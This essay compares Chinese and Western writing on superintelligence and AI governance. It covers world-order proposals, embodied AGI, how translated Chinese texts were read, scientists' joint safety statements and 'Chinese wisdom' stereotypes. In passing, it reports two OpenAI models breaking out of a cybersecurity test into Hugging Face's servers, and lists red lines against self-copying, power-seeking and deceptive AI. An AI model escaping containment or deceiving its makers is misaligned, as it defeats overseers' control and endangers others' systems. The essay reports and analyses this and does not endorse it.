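Some Western authors also hope that a superintelligence would become good by itself, reasoning that a clever enough mind would discover the right values. Rendall and colleagues reply that it might know what is right and still not do it. Zeng's version partly avoids this objection, because empathy is a motive as well as a kind of knowledge. But a machine could imitate empathy very well, so its makers would need a way to tell real empathy from imitation before giving it power.

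### World order as a condition of safety

Most English-language proposals for governing superintelligence are for agreements between states as they exist now. Rendall and colleagues list many of them, including a moratorium, an international agency, and a single joint project along the lines of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Zhao Tingyang thinks the political order itself has to change before people can live safely with superintelligence.

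Top American officials doubt that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement on AI with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). A treaty between rivals needs inspectors because each side has a reason to cheat. In a political order that really included everyone, that reason to cheat would be much weaker. Zhao's proposal addresses the cause of the problem, but it is much harder to carry out than a treaty, and AI may advance too quickly for it to be done in time. Westerners had the same idea when they called for world government after the invention of the atomic bomb, but it is rare in current English-language writing on AI.

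Zhao's idea could be useful even to readers who think it will never happen. Someone who asks what political order would make superintelligence safe may notice that a treaty covering only computing power does not reduce the motive to race.

### Slow AGI and fissured AGI

In much of the English-language debate, people expect AGI to arrive quickly, through larger models and automated research. Some Chinese scientists, including Zhu Song-Chun and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think that intelligence needs a body. Their view implies a slower route, because robots have to learn in real time. If they are right, governments would have longer to negotiate and could monitor activity in factories more easily than in data centres.

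This idea has the best-known Western counterpart. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that AI has to learn how the physical world works and that language alone is not enough. Recent events have also weakened this idea the most. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their most sophisticated models to train the next generation. That work does not require robots. The embodied route may still produce machines that do things chatbots cannot, but it would be unwise to assume that a need for embodiment will delay advanced AI.

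In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang Qingfeng (2025) questions the idea that AI develops smoothly along a single path from narrow AI to superintelligence. He compares its development to a rock with fissures that have not yet fully broken, and sorts these into technological, philosophical and ontological ones. If he is right, a lead of several months at one stage may do little to predict who will be ahead at the next, which would make "winning" an even vaguer goal. English-language researchers often point out that AI's abilities are uneven, but they usually still measure progress along a single line.

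Not all Chinese authors offer an alternative to the Western story, however. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that Americans tell a "heroic narrative" about AGI, in which one laboratory takes humanity into a new era, and that he does not see that kind of "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. That may be true of officials, but Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI defends AGI as the way to raise the upper limit of human civilisation, and Li's idea of a third cognitive revolution is also grand.

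### What readers did with three translated texts

The Chinese text on AGI most widely read in English is probably an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He gave it to a Chinese business outlet in July 2024, and ChinaTalk published a translation that November, when few people outside China had heard of the company. Two months later DeepSeek's new model shook the stock market, and journalists and analysts who needed to know who Liang was found the translation already available.

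Different people quoted different parts of Liang's interview. He said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Supporters of American export controls quoted this as proof that the controls worked. Admirers of open-source software quoted his remark that publishing models is more a cultural matter than a commercial one. Kyle Chan, who doubts that Beijing is devoted to AGI, quotes Liang's statement that AGI is DeepSeek's destination as evidence that some company founders are. These are fair uses of the interview, but most of them treat it as evidence about China. There was much less discussion of whether Liang is right about how to reach AGI.

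State security minister Chen Yixin's essay on the risks of AI caught the Trump administration's attention within days. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that it accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi Jinping's government. The official was interested in its warning that runaway AI could threaten the Party's control, a danger that might give Beijing a reason to negotiate. Mint opened its report with a different passage, apparently from the same essay, in which AI is the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. Chen seems to believe both that AI is dangerous and that it is central to the rivalry, as many American officials do, so readers of only one report would get a very incomplete idea of his position.

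The third text appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, in November 2026, a few days before Donald Trump met Xi at a summit in Shenzhen. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs cautioned that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst", that the article may express only the journal's view, and that it does not call for slowing down. English readers who saw these cautions could take the warning seriously without concluding that Beijing had changed its policy.

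The day after the November meeting, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI. It is hard to credit the translated warnings for this, because the two leaders had already agreed to start talks in the spring, and China's short record of the meeting adds few details.

Translated texts can also appeal to readers who enjoy a fight. When Ding asked ChinAI's subscribers which article to translate, an editorial in *Beijing Cultural Review* won the most one-sided vote in almost 20 rounds. It contrasts America's "runaway tech capital" with DeepSeek's open models, and credits DeepSeek with showing that innovation does not depend on the amount of capital. The editorial presents DeepSeek as a socialist alternative, although its founder, Liang, made his money running a hedge fund. It also raises worries about work, ethics and social ties that many English readers share, but the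 subscribers probably chose it for its attack on American tech capital.

English texts have the same effect in China. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

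### Joint statements by scientists

Direct conversation has produced clearer results than reading. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety. By April 2026 scientists from China, the West and elsewhere had met five times, according to *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a report from Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. Each meeting ended with a joint statement.

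| Meeting | Date | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons or mount cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Plans for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and research on how to verify agreements |
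| Shanghai | July 2025 | Proof from developers that advanced systems stay aligned and under human control, and red lines that others can check |
| London | April 2026 | Joint defence against AI-driven cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The red lines signed in Beijing are almost the same as those that Zhou Bowen and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory set out later that year in their paper on the 45-degree line, so the scientists on both sides seem to agree on substance. In London, the signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The focus had moved from losing control of AI towards its misuse by criminals and terrorists, a danger on which Beijing and Washington could cooperate without much trust.

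The statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on specific dangers and how to word them, which is useful to anyone drafting a treaty. They bind no government, and they aren't evidence that the meetings changed anyone's mind. The organisers invited people who were already worried, and Bengio and Russell had warned about superintelligence for years.

Appearing in public with Chinese experts can draw political attacks, though. After Bernie Sanders shared a panel with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi in the spring of 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, Transformer reports. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the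 global standard, but in November he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

### "Chinese wisdom" as a stereotype

Readers who want an alternative to Silicon Valley may also be too willing to believe that China has one. A commentary in Asia Times claims that the most "culturally prepared" societies are best placed to steer superintelligence, and that China's Confucian and Daoist background puts it ahead of most. It argues that when machines make work unnecessary, the West will face a crisis of meaning, while East Asians will cope better because thinkers in their tradition have been asking what human beings are for over two thousand years.

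The commentary takes this theory from Lawrence Taub, an American futurist who divided history into ages of priests, warriors, merchants and workers, with a new spiritual age to come. It quotes no Chinese author on AI. It also contradicts itself, since it attributes East Asia's success to devotion to work and then predicts that East Asians will miss work less than anyone else. William Kelly, an expert on Taub whom the commentary cites, expects East Asia to face the same emptiness as the West. The commentary leaves out Gan Chunsong's horror of self-aware machines and Di Dongsheng's grim forecast for people without work. A few translated essays would help correct this kind of article.

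Chinese state media also often use concern about AI safety to criticise the United States. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) wrote about it on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets out of Control?"). Zhong explains the danger well, using Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole Earth into paper clips. Even if everything an AI says is safe, Zhong notes, hundreds of small actions can add up to something its designers never imagined. But the essay then argues that American policy neglects safety for the sake of the market, and ends by objecting to countries that "overstretch" the idea of national security, which is Beijing's usual complaint about export controls. Readers who dismissed the whole essay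 as propaganda would miss a sound point about AI agents, though they would have reason not to accept all of it, since China's own companies are racing to build such agents.

*Machine Decision Is Not Final*, published by Urbanomic in September 2025, was edited by Anna Greenspan, Bogna Konior, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland with support from New York University Shanghai. Its 24 contributors include the novelists Xia Jia and Chen Qiufan, and its subjects range from the history of Chinese cybernetics to data centres in Guizhou province. The editors write that they "do not wish to distil a single 'Chinese' philosophy of artificial intelligence". They want to show that nobody can understand AI from one part of the world alone.

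An excerpt in Big Think directly answers Bing Song, who explains China's calm about AI partly through Daoism. The Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* warns righteous people to leave "clever machines" alone. Europeans had similar fears, and one nineteenth-century German critic called it blasphemous even to want to capture images with a camera. Chinese tradition also includes enthusiasts for technology, such as the eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo, who saw no conflict between it and Confucius, and the Buddhists who were among the first to use printing. A tradition this varied can support almost any attitude to AI, so people tend to quote the part that suits them. The excerpt warns that talk of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI can serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions.

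The volume has an obvious gap as an introduction to the Chinese debate about superintelligence, because Zhao, Yang Qingfeng, Zeng and Huang Tiejun did not contribute to it. Most of the book is about China and AI in a broad cultural sense. Readers will learn more from it about what can go wrong when foreigners look for a Chinese view than about what Chinese philosophers and scientists argue.

Bratton, an American theorist of technology, closes the book with an "Apology for Western Theory of AI". In philosophy an apology can be a defence, and there is a good case for one here, because Chinese authors use a lot of Western theory themselves, as Yang's team does with Hobbes and Wang Huanchao with Isaiah Berlin. Readers who turned to Chinese writing to escape Western ideas would find them there too, often used in ways their authors never thought of.
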